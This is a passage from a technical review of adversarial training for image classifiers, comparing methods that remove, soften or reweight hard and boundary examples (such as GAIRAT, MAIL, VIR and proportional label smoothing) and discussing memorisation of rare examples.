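Class balance may explain why Liu and colleagues saw no gain from removal once they stopped training early. They kept their subsets balanced, whereas Lee and colleagues removed the hardest images regardless of class, and these came disproportionately from five animal classes (birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs). When Lee and colleagues instead removed the hardest 10% of each class under TRADES, robust accuracy was 54.22%, against 54.64% for the unbalanced removal and 54.08% for the full data. Balanced removal also scored lower than unbalanced removal with three other difficulty measures, and in those cases it was slightly below the full-data result.

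So part of the gain may come from showing the network fewer cats and birds near the end of training, which could shift its predictions towards classes that are easier to defend. Robust accuracy for each class after removal would show whether this happens, but Lee and colleagues report it only for a different method.

### Signs of memorising

A network that relies on memorising an image should do well on it only if the image is in the training set. Lee and colleagues tested this with the 5,000 hardest images. Robust accuracy on these images reached 100% when they were included in adversarial training and was 0% when they were left out. The network did well on easy images either way.

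The 0% is not very surprising. The images were selected because networks kept getting them wrong even while training on them, so a network that had never seen them was unlikely to do well. The 100% is more informative, because it means the network eventually fits images that it could not learn for most of the run.

Their most informative test replaced the labels of the 5,000 hardest images with random ones:

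| Treatment of the 5,000 hardest images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 86.82% | 46.07% |
| Random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% |
| Removed | 85.99% | 48.81% |

Compared with random labels, the correct labels raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points but robust accuracy by only 0.4 points. By the end of training, the network was learning almost nothing from these images that helped it resist attacks.

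Lee and colleagues also trained on the 10,000 hardest images alone, as Liu and colleagues had done, with the following results:

| Training | Clean, easiest 10,000 | Clean, hardest 10,000 | Robust, easiest 10,000 | Robust, hardest 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.46% | 77.60% | – | – |
| PGD, 4/255 | 69.65% | 32.17% | 51.51% | 9.04% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 61.63% | 19.92% | 39.56% | 8.68% |

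Label errors are at most a small part of the reason robust accuracy was only 8.68%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Standard training did nearly as well on the hardest images as on the easiest, which it could not have done if most of the hard images had wrong labels.

### A theorem about memorised features

Lee and colleagues explain these results with a model in which each example has three kinds of feature. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the features have normally distributed noise, and their averages are as follows:

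| Feature | Normal example | Hard example in training | New hard example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | $\eta y$ | 0 | 0 |
| Weak (many of them) | $\beta\eta y$ | $\beta\eta y$ | $\beta\eta y$ |
| Memorised | 0 | $\eta y$ | $\beta\eta y$ |

The budget satisfies $\beta\eta < \epsilon < \eta$, so an attacker can reverse a feature with average $\beta\eta y$ but not one with average $\eta y$. Adversarial training on $m$ normal and $n$ hard examples then ignores the weak features and gives the other two these weights:

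$$w_{\text{robust}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}} \qquad\qquad w_{\text{memorised}} = \frac{n}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}$$

Adding hard examples shifts weight from the robust feature to the memorised one. According to the theorems, as $n$ grows, robust accuracy falls on new examples, both normal and hard. Clean accuracy falls on normal examples and rises on hard ones.

The model in the table already assumes that hard examples are useless for robustness. New hard examples have no feature that survives an attack, so no classifier could be robust on them. Normal examples have no memorised feature, so whatever the network learns from hard examples cannot help it on normal ones. The theorems add only that training on hard examples does harm.

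That remaining step depends on the bias $b$ of the classifier, which predicts the sign of $w \cdot x + b$. The proofs assume that $b$ is nonzero and does not change with $n$. If $b = 0$, a normal example's prediction depends only on the sign of its robust feature, so shrinking that feature's weight changes nothing and hard examples do no harm. The two classes are mirror images and equally common, so there is no obvious reason for training to produce a nonzero bias.

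Even with a bias, the effect is small. When $\eta = 2$, $\epsilon = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and hard examples make up 20% of the training set, removing them raises robust accuracy on normal examples from 81.1% to 81.2%. With $b = 0$, this accuracy is 84.1% however many hard examples there are. The gain of 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 therefore probably has another cause, such as a deep network bending its boundary to fit the hard images, which a linear model can't do.

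The model also implies that removing every hard example is best, but robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell when more than about 20% were removed. Lee and colleagues attribute this drop to real images not dividing cleanly into two kinds.

### Softer labels and lower weights

Because the right cut-off is hard to find, Lee and colleagues propose keeping every image and softening its label in proportion to its difficulty. They count each image's errors up to epoch 90 and rescale the counts to a difficulty $S$ between 0 and 1. From then on, the target for the true class is

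$$1 - (1-\lambda)\,S$$

and the other classes share the rest equally. With $\lambda = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10, the easiest image keeps a target of 1. The hardest gets 0.5 for its true class and about 0.056 for each of the other nine.

The next table gives robust accuracy under A³, the strongest attack in the paper's main comparison. STL-10 is a set of larger photographs with only 5,000 labelled training images. Uniform smoothing softens every label by the same amount, usually set close to the proportional method's average.

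| Dataset, training and budget | All images | Hardest 10% removed | Uniform smoothing | Proportional smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 8/255 | 51.80% | 52.56% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, 8/255 | 54.08% | 54.64% | 54.02% | 55.19% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD, 8/255 | 27.36% | 28.05% | 27.67% | 29.33% |
| SVHN, PGD, 8/255 | 35.20% | 40.87% | 38.44% | 42.01% |
| STL-10, PGD, 8/255 | 33.12% | 33.15% | 32.05% | 34.75% |
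| CIFAR-10, PGD, 2/255 | 83.04% | 82.70% | 83.13% | 84.51% |

Proportional smoothing was best in every row, and on CIFAR-10 with PGD it left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 87.13%. It also beat removing 10,000 images on both measures. Uniform smoothing had little effect outside SVHN, so the gain comes from concentrating the smoothing on hard images. A change in class balance can't explain the gain, because robust accuracy rose by 1.0 point in the five easier classes and by 3.5 points in the five harder ones.

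PGD would have been a misleading test here too. On SVHN, proportional smoothing scored 76.53% under PGD and 42.01% under A³. On CIFAR-10, removing the hardest 10% of examples lowered accuracy by 0.3 points under PGD but raised it by 0.8 points under A³, much as Dong and colleagues had found.

Lee and colleagues' proof does not establish that proportional smoothing is optimal. It minimises an expression that is linear in the smoothing factors, each limited to between 0.5 and 1, so the minimum lies at the ends of that range. Each label should then either stay as it is or become an even split between the two classes, and an even split gives an example no influence on the weights in their model. Taken literally, the proof supports removing the hard examples, and the reason to prefer softening their labels comes from the experiments.

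Another way to keep hard images is to give them less weight. Liu and colleagues tried this in a fast form of adversarial training that takes one attack step per epoch, starting from the previous epoch's perturbation. They weighted each image by the probability that the network gave its true class under attack, so hard images counted for less. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.48% to 46.15%. Replacing part of each label with a running average of the network's own predictions worked much better, reaching 51.17%. This matched the accuracy of the best rival method they listed and took about a quarter of the time.

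They also fine-tuned a network that was already robust, using 500,000 extra images. Five epochs of ordinary adversarial training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.01% to 55.49%. Giving hard images lower weights and penalizing changes in the prediction under attack raised it to 56.99%.

The weighting did not work in ordinary adversarial training. When Lee and colleagues tried it there, clean accuracy fell to 25.91% and robust accuracy to 21.93%. One possible reason is that an image with a low probability gets a low weight, so the network never learns it and its weight stays low. Lee and colleagues' own version, which set the weights from each image's training record, reached 86.1% clean accuracy and 53.2% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy was higher than without weighting but its clean accuracy was lower, and proportional smoothing did better on both measures. GAIRAT instead gives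 hard images more weight.

### Do small-loss examples cause the overfitting?

Yu and colleagues blame robust overfitting on small-loss images, which seem like the opposite of hard examples. They ran adversarial training with perturbations of up to 8/255 and left out images whose loss fell within a chosen range. Leaving out small-loss images from the start eliminated robust overfitting, but it still occurred when they left out large-loss images from about epoch 100. They suggest that as the network becomes more robust, the attack on some images grows too weak for the network to learn anything useful from them, and fitting those images does harm.

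The disagreement is partly due to a difference in what is measured. Liu and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, measure an example's difficulty over many epochs, while Yu and colleagues use its current loss. An image that the network failed on for 100 epochs and then memorised is therefore a hard example with a small loss.

Evidence from Yu and colleagues links hard images to overfitting. They separated images whose loss was already small before the learning rate fell from those whose loss became small afterwards, and found that the second group caused most of the overfitting. Hard images resemble this second group because their losses also fall late. In tests by Lee and colleagues, the network eventually classified up to 100% of the hard images correctly under attack.

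Losses described as "small" can also be fairly high. On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues set the threshold for their remedy at a loss of 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 22% for the true class. The network may still misclassify an image above that probability. Skipping images whenever their loss drops below such a threshold stops the network from fitting any image closely, including the hard ones, rather than removing a fixed set of easy images.

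Small losses on easy images seem harmless. Yu and colleagues saw no robust overfitting at small perturbation budgets, even though most training images had small losses. Liu and colleagues also saw none when they trained on the 10,000 easiest images.

It is harder to explain why removing large-loss images failed, since many of the images with large losses at epoch 100 must be hard. Perhaps the network then memorised moderately hard images that were not removed. Dong and colleagues had to remove about 30% of CIFAR-10 before the overfitting disappeared under PGD training. Lee and colleagues reported that removal raised robust accuracy, which can happen without eliminating the overfitting.

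As a remedy, Yu and colleagues propose keeping all the images but raising the loss on those below the threshold. Their first version multiplied the loss on these images to give them more influence. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.90% under PGD but only 28.12% under AutoAttack, far below that of ordinary adversarial training. The second version shifts the network's parameters in the direction that raises the loss on these images, then computes the training update at the shifted parameters. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.70% at the best epoch and 50.32% at the last, compared with 47.99% and 42.08% for ordinary adversarial training.

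*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) measured how well a network trained with this second version fits its training images. After 200 epochs, the network gave the true class an average probability of about 0.4, and only 20% of the images had a loss below 0.5. The network was too uncertain about its training set to have memorised much of it.

If shifting the parameters and softening the labels both work by preventing memorisation, each should help less when the other is already in use. Lee and colleagues combined proportional smoothing with an older method that shifts the parameters against all the images. Smoothing added 0.6 points of robust accuracy in that combination (from 55.54% to 56.09%), compared with 1.1 points when added to TRADES alone. A half-point difference between single runs is weak evidence, but it is in the direction we would expect if both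 methods prevent memorisation.

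## The opposite policy: concentrating on examples near the boundary

Other methods focus training on the images that an attacker can most easily change, because a network's capacity and a developer's computing time are both limited. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, which introduced GAIRAT, bases its argument on limited capacity. Networks that easily fit all of CIFAR-10 in standard training still misclassified many perturbed training images after 100 epochs of adversarial training, and much larger networks reduced this error only slightly. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, a ResNet-18 had difficulty fitting even the unaltered images.

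A network that can't fit every example should fit the ones that determine where the boundary goes. In the one-dimensional example with separated classes, the points −1 and 3 set the threshold, and moving the other four farther out would not have moved it. An image far from the boundary already withstands the attack, yet attacking it takes as much computation as attacking a vulnerable one. The number of safe images also grows during training and jumps when the learning rate falls. The GAIRAT paper attributes robust overfitting to this growth, because the safe images eventually outweigh the few vulnerable ones.

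Ordinary training already favours images near the boundary somewhat, since they have a higher loss. The paper argues that this works less well in adversarial training, because the network learns to avoid a high loss on perturbed images. The loss then becomes a poorer guide to which images matter, so the developer has to set the images' weights explicitly.

The capacity argument has a weakness. Lee and colleagues' network eventually classified all of its 5,000 hardest training images correctly under attack, so a network trained for long enough may be able to fit the vulnerable images and still generalise badly.

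### GAIRAT's weights and reported gains

GAIRAT multiplies each image's loss under attack by a weight that depends on $\kappa$, the number of PGD steps needed to change the prediction:

$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

$K$ is the maximum number of steps, and $\lambda$ sets where the weight starts to fall. With $K = 10$ and $\lambda = -1$, the weights are:

| Steps needed, $\kappa$ | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
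|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.000006 |

The training program then rescales the weights within each minibatch. An image that the network misclassifies before any attack counts about 160,000 times as much as one that withstands all ten steps of the attack. GAIRAT therefore nearly removes the safest images from training, which is the reverse of EasyCore. GAIRAT weights all images equally at first, because distances to the boundary mean little before the network has learned much.

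The paper tested GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 with a WideResNet (WRN-32-10) and reported medians over five runs. PGD+ runs 40 steps from each of five random starting points.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial, best epoch | 86.92% | 51.96% | 51.28% |
| GAIRAT, best epoch | 85.75% | 57.81% | 55.61% |
| Ordinary adversarial, last epoch | 86.62% | 46.73% | 46.08% |
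| GAIRAT, last epoch | 85.49% | 53.76% | 50.32% |

GAIRAT raised robust accuracy by 4 to 7 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 1. The paper also combined its weights with friendly adversarial training, which stops each attack soon after it succeeds. The combination beat ordinary adversarial training on both measures, reaching 88.59% clean accuracy and 53.50% accuracy under PGD+ at the best epoch. The paper conjectured from this that robustness and clean accuracy need not conflict.

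It also says that GAIRAT relieves robust overfitting, but the table only partly supports this. Between the best and last epochs, accuracy under PGD+ fell by 5.3 points with GAIRAT and 5.2 points with ordinary training.

### What remained after a different attack

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with a version of PGD that multiplies the network's logits by a constant before computing the loss. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change the prediction, so any perturbation that fools the scaled network also fools the original. They tried constants from 0.01 to 100, and 10 worked best against GAIRAT.

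| Training | PGD, 20 steps | Same, logits × 10 | PGD+ | Same, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| Friendly adversarial | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Scaling the logits strengthened the attack on GAIRAT but weakened it on the other two networks. Under the most effective attack on each network, robust accuracy was 43.3% for GAIRAT and 46.1% for ordinary adversarial training. PGD with 200 small steps had not exposed this weakness in GAIRAT.

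Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on this network. Wang and colleagues ran it on their own GAIRAT networks and found a larger gap. A ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 33.35% with GAIRAT and 44.90% with ordinary adversarial training, and a WRN-32-10 had 40.30% and 48.46%. GAIRAT's apparent gain was a loss of 8 to 12 points under AutoAttack. An earlier GAIRAT network had scored 59% under AutoAttack, but it was trained on extra images, which raise robust accuracy by themselves.

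### Why PGD overestimated GAIRAT

PGD follows the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss, which can be written as

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \big(\nabla f_k - \nabla f_y\big)$$

Here $y$ is the true class and $p_k$ is the network's probability for class $k$. The attack therefore pushes the image towards all the rival classes at once, in proportion to their probabilities, although it only needs to reach one of them.

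Suppose the true class has a logit of 1, one rival class has 0.8 and eight others have 0. The probabilities are fairly even, so the close rival gets only 22% of the weight in the sum, and the attack mostly pushes towards classes it may never reach. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the close rival's share to 99.7%. The problem with small logits is the opposite of the one with very large logits, where the gradient rounds to zero.

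Hitaj and colleagues attribute GAIRAT's apparent robustness to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients fail to lead the attack to adversarial examples that exist. They say that scaling the logits gives a stronger gradient. But PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so the gradient's length shouldn't matter unless it rounds to zero. Scaling more likely helps the attack by changing the gradient's direction. GAIRAT's weights could produce small logits because an image's weight falls almost to zero once it withstands the attack, so training then does little to raise its logits further.

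Results from other attacks fit this explanation. The Carlini–Wagner loss compares the true class only with the highest-scoring other class. Wang and colleagues found that an attack using this loss left the GAIRAT ResNet-18 with 39.86% accuracy, compared with 51.61% for ordinary adversarial training. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) reports results for a larger GAIRAT network attacked with Square, the part of AutoAttack that uses random search instead of gradients. Square reduced accuracy to 51.97%, while 100 steps of PGD reduced it only to 57.09%. An attack with access to gradients should normally do better than one without, so the gradients PGD followed were probably misleading.

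Misleading gradients explain why PGD missed the weakness, but not why GAIRAT was less robust than ordinary training. One possible reason is that GAIRAT's weights come from PGD, so it may neglect images vulnerable to other attacks. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* found that in a GAIRAT network too, the most vulnerable images differed between attacks. The GAIRAT paper acknowledges that the method does not resist all attacks equally well. Another possible reason, suggested by Fakorede and colleagues, is that GAIRAT gives safe images too little weight.

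### Smoother weights

MAIL, the method of Wang and colleagues, replaces GAIRAT's step count with the probabilistic margin $PM$, the true class's lead in probability, usually measured on the perturbed image. The weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\gamma(PM - \beta)}}$$

They used different settings for MAIL-AT, which is based on ordinary adversarial training, and for MAIL-TRADES.

| Margin under attack | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
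|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL-AT weight ($\gamma = 10$, $\beta = -0.5$) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 0.0000003 |
| MAIL-TRADES weight ($\gamma = 2$, $\beta = 0$) | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

MAIL-AT's weights fall as steeply as GAIRAT's. An image that the attack brings exactly to the boundary gets about 1/150 the weight of one it pushes deep into another class. In MAIL-TRADES, the largest weight is only about seven times the smallest, and the weights apply only to the term that penalizes changes in the output under attack. Every image still counts equally in the term for unaltered images.

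These are the results on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. The first three columns are for ResNet-18.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, WRN-32-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 84.86% | 48.91% | 44.90% | 48.46% |
| GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 33.35% | 40.30% |
| MAIL-AT | 84.52% | 55.25% | 44.22% | 47.10% |
| TRADES | 84.00% | 52.66% | 48.10% | 53.40% |
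| MAIL-TRADES | 81.84% | 53.68% | 50.60% | 53.90% |

MAIL-AT recovered most of the accuracy GAIRAT had lost, but under AutoAttack it was still slightly worse than unweighted training. MAIL-TRADES beat TRADES by 2.5 points on the smaller network and 0.5 on the larger one, but lost more than 2 points of clean accuracy on both. The smaller gain on the larger network fits the capacity argument, since prioritizing some images over others matters less when a network has more capacity.

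Fakorede and colleagues proposed vulnerability-aware instance reweighting (VIR), which combines two signs of vulnerability:

$$w = \alpha\, e^{-\gamma\, p_y(x)} \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big) + \beta$$

The first factor is large when the network gives the true class a low probability on the unaltered image $x$. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the attack changes the network's output probabilities, with $x'$ as the perturbed image. The constant $\beta$ keeps any weight from falling to zero. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack, averaged over four runs:

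| Dataset and network | Ordinary adversarial | VIR-AT | TRADES | VIR-TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 47.92% | 48.21% | 48.32% | 51.03% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 51.90% | 51.94% | 53.09% | 54.55% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.75% | 24.73% | 24.83% | 26.25% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 45.94% | 45.91% | 45.64% | 50.06% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 18.06% | 18.42% | 16.81% | 18.68% |

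Compared with a baseline of ordinary adversarial training, VIR-AT raised accuracy under PGD by 2.7 to 6.8 points but made almost no difference under AutoAttack. GAIRAT also lost much of its PGD gain under stronger attacks, but VIR-AT did not fall meaningfully below the baseline. VIR-AT also beat MAIL-AT by 4 to 5 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but that comparison is unreliable. The MAIL-AT figures match those of Wang and colleagues to the second decimal place, even where the networks differ, so Fakorede and colleagues probably reused them. Their own baseline was about 3 points higher than that of Wang and colleagues.

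VIR-TRADES did better, with gains of 1.4 to 4.4 points over TRADES, but its settings also put more total weight on robustness. With the constant $\beta$ at 1.6 and the usual TRADES weight at 5, every image's robustness term has a weight of at least 8. In the TRADES baseline, the weight is 4 for ResNet-18 and 6 for the larger network. Raising that weight improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy, without favouring any image, and clean accuracy fell in four of the five rows. Comparing VIR-TRADES with TRADES at the same total weight would show how much of the gain comes from favouring vulnerable images.

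### Attacking only some of the images

Other methods try to save time by attacking fewer images. Feng and colleagues filter out images far from the boundary in fast adversarial training, which usually takes a single attack step. They report that their method is up to 76% more efficient than the best existing fast methods, with higher clean and robust accuracy. They tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, for ordinary training and for searching for robust network designs. Because the methods they compared against are already fast, the saving over 10-step PGD should be larger. GAIRAT's results are a reason to judge the gain in robustness by AutoAttack rather than PGD.

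*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* adversarially perturbs a quarter of the images in each minibatch. It chooses them at random, with probabilities proportional to $1/|M|$, where $M$ is the logit margin, so images near the boundary are most likely to be chosen. The training loss is the average loss on the perturbed images plus a multiple of the average loss on the whole unaltered minibatch. For the first two epochs, while margins are unreliable, every image is equally likely to be chosen.

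| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack every image | 97.78% | 91.14% | 78.73% | 38.02% |
| Attack a quarter, small margins | 98.11% | 91.25% | 79.32% | 40.25% |
| Attack a random quarter | 97.37% | 88.98% | 71.28% | 30.23% |

Against a 40-step PGD attack, choosing images by margin matched or beat attacking every image during training, and it did much better than random choice on CIFAR-10. Another method in the paper, choosing images whose gradients point in the same direction as the minibatch's average gradient, reached only 32.19% on CIFAR-10. The paper lists AutoAttack among its tests, but its results tables include only PGD.

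The saving in time was smaller than the paper claims. It reports that computation fell by a factor of about three on MNIST and by half on CIFAR-10. Passes through the network fell from 22 per image to about 7.5, which also suggests a factor of nearly three. But measured training time on CIFAR-10 fell only from 255.6 to 198.5 minutes, a 22% reduction that the paper describes as nearly twofold.

Asante and colleagues later repeated the comparison and added their own stability score, which measures how much altering a picture changes the logits. They attacked the 20% or 30% of each minibatch with the highest scores and trained on the rest unaltered. These are their accuracies under 50 steps of PGD, averaged over three runs, with 20% attacked:

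| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack every image | 93.86% | 36.09% | 14.21% | 8.81% |
| Attack 20%, unstable images | 93.52% | 38.49% | 18.27% | 12.90% |
| Attack 20%, small margins | 91.60% | 31.92% | 12.83% | 5.85% |
| Attack a random 20% | 91.82% | 31.95% | 10.22% | 8.79% |

Here, choosing by margin did no better than random choice on CIFAR-10, worse on Tiny-ImageNet and better only on CIFAR-100, so the earlier paper's 10-point advantage on CIFAR-10 did not reappear. One difference is that the earlier paper averages the loss under attack over only the selected images, which gives each of them more weight, while Asante and colleagues' own method averages it over the whole minibatch.

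Their score gave the best results on the three harder datasets. But an unstable image can still be far from the boundary if its margin is large, so this result is not direct evidence for choosing images near the boundary.

The method's time savings also differed strangely between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have the same number of images of the same size. The method took about 16 minutes on each, but ordinary adversarial training took 18.7 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 36.6 on CIFAR-100. Much of the 56% saving reported for CIFAR-100 therefore probably comes from a difference in settings or hardware.

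In both papers, the networks trained by attacking every image reached only 36% to 38% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, while the ResNet-18 that Fakorede and colleagues trained in the ordinary way reached 51.6% under 100-step PGD. The networks may have been trained too briefly for either comparison to show which method eventually gives the most robust network.

### Choosing extra images near the boundary

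The most robust CIFAR-10 networks are trained on far more than the original 50,000 images. In semi-supervised adversarial training, a developer trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses it to label many extra ones, and then trains a network adversarially on both sets. In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) tested whether a small part of the extra data would be enough.

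Their best method clusters the extra images by their activations in the ordinary classifier's last hidden layer. It then finds the images that are almost equally far from the two nearest cluster centres, since these probably lie between two classes. This avoids attacking hundreds of thousands of images, although an image found this way does not necessarily have a small robustness radius.

They trained WRN-28-10 networks with TRADES at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The extra data was either 500,000 images from the web or a million images generated by a diffusion model.

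| Extra data used | AutoAttack, web images | Hours | AutoAttack, generated images | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 10.7 | 49.2% | 10.7 |
| Random 20% | 54.2% | 14.3 | 54.2% | 14.3 |
| Selected 20% | 57.8% | 14.8 | 57.2% | 15.3 |
| All | 58.6% | 28.5 | 58.4% | 57.1 |

The selected fifth gave 3 to 3.6 points more than a random fifth and came within about a point of the result with all the data. Selection came even closer to the full-data result on SVHN, where a selected tenth of the extra data reached 75.2%, compared with 75.3% for all of it and 73.0% for a random tenth. Unlike most of the results for selective attacks, these gains hold under AutoAttack.

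However, a developer with the full collection could save about as much time by stopping training early. Ghosh and colleagues define an epoch as 50,000 images regardless of the dataset's size, and the networks trained on selected data reached their best accuracy after about 100 epochs. When training on all the web images also stopped at 100 epochs, robust accuracy was 57.6%, almost the same as with the selected fifth. With generated images, selection kept an advantage of 1.3 points at 100 epochs.

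Selection can also reduce the time needed to make the images. Ghosh and colleagues adjusted the diffusion model to produce images near the boundary directly, so it had to make only 200,000. Robust accuracy was 57.4%, and the total time, including generation, fell from 19.1 hours to 15.7.

Accuracy was highest when the chosen images included some near the boundary and some farther away. With a fifth of the generated images, the best mix was 40% near the boundary and 60% farther away. With a tenth of the extra SVHN images, it was 60% near and 40% farther away. Ghosh and colleagues found that choosing only images near the boundary led to overfitting.

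### Comparing the two policies

The methods differ most in what happens to the images they do not favour:

| Method | Favoured images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT, MAIL-AT | Misclassified or easily attacked | Almost no weight |
| MAIL-TRADES, VIR-TRADES | Misclassified or easily attacked | Less weight on robustness, full weight on clean accuracy |
| *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* | Small margins | In training, unperturbed |
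| Ghosh and colleagues | A mix of ambiguous and typical extra images | Unused, but all labelled images stay |
| Removing hard examples | All but the hardest | Removed |

GAIRAT and MAIL-AT conflict most directly with removing hard images, because they nearly remove the safe ones instead. Under AutoAttack, both did worse than treating all images equally. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that leaving out the 10,000 easiest images lowered robust accuracy. The more successful methods favour vulnerable images but keep safe ones in training, so their results do not show that hard images should stay.

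The two policies conflict more sharply because they act on hard images at about the same stage of training. GAIRAT, MAIL and VIR all introduce their weights around the first cut in the learning rate, which increases the influence of these images. Networks begin to memorise hard images at about that stage, which is why Lee and colleagues removed them near the end of training.

Methods that favour images near the boundary also differ in how they treat misclassified images, which include many of the hardest. GAIRAT gives them the largest weight. Its paper suggests that a developer might discard images far on the wrong side of the boundary as outliers, but GAIRAT does not do this. MAIL also favours misclassified images, and MART, another form of adversarial training, has a special term for them in its loss, as *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*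 (2023) describes. In their later work on varying the perturbation budget between images, Fakorede and colleagues count any misclassified image as vulnerable, and more vulnerable the more negative its margin is.

*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* treats them differently because it ignores the margin's sign. The method is equally likely to attack images with margins of −0.2 and 0.2, and each is 40 times as likely to be drawn first as an image with a margin of −8 or 8. It therefore rarely attacks a mislabelled image for which the network confidently predicts a different label, just as it rarely attacks an image the network classifies correctly by a wide margin. The method may avoid attacking many of the images that Lee and colleagues would remove, although it still trains on them unperturbed.

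VIR also limits the weight of such images, because an attack barely changes the output for an image that the network already misclassifies confidently. An experiment with its two factors suggests that this helps. Weighting CIFAR-10 images only by the low probability of their true class cut accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.92% to 45.48%. Including the second factor and the constant raised it to 48.21%. The full formula also changes the weights of other images, so the misclassified ones may not account for all of the recovery.

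Finally, the policies often serve different aims. Lee and colleagues wanted the highest robust accuracy from a full training run, and removed hard images once memorising became a problem. The methods that attack only part of each minibatch are meant to reach a given accuracy sooner. A developer with little computing time may benefit from attacking vulnerable images and finish training before the network memorises the hard ones.

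## Which clean accuracy is lost

When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest fifth of CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Most of the evidence suggests that such a drop comes from many more errors on a few kinds of picture, rather than slightly more errors on every kind. When Carlini and colleagues trained networks only on well-represented images, nearly all the lost accuracy was on outlier test images.

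### Rare subtypes

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why a model may need its hard examples. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as bird species photographed in different settings. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so the distribution has a long tail. A model probably won't do well on a subpopulation until it has trained on at least one example from it.

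Suppose a subpopulation makes up $1/n$ of all inputs. A training set of $n$ examples then contains one member of it on average, and fitting that one example can lower the model's error by about $1/n$. The gain is tiny, but the tail contains many such subpopulations. Feldman proves that

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{one-off examples misclassified}]$$

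$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

A one-off example is the only one from its subpopulation in the training set, and $\alpha$ is a subpopulation's frequency. The ratio $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once. Feldman's example has $n = 50{,}000$ training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the training examples are one-offs, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With ten classes, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and a model that doesn't fit the one-offs has an error about 7 points higher.

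To a developer selecting data, a single example from a rare but real subpopulation looks the same as an outlier that will never recur. A model has to fit both kinds to benefit from the useful ones, and a developer who removes hard examples loses both. If a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, however, the model can infer the right label, and fitting the wrong one can do harm.

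The theorem assumes that the model can't work out a one-off's label from the other examples. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets. The benefit of rare examples could be larger than the theorem implies, since *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that fitting them can help a model with inputs that combine several rare features.

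### How much the rare images matter

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested the theory on real images. It defines an image's memorisation score as how much including the image in training raises the chance that the network classifies it correctly. To estimate the scores, Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on subsets of ImageNet. For each image, they then compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it.

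About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. On average, then, the memorised images contributed only slightly more to test accuracy than random ones.

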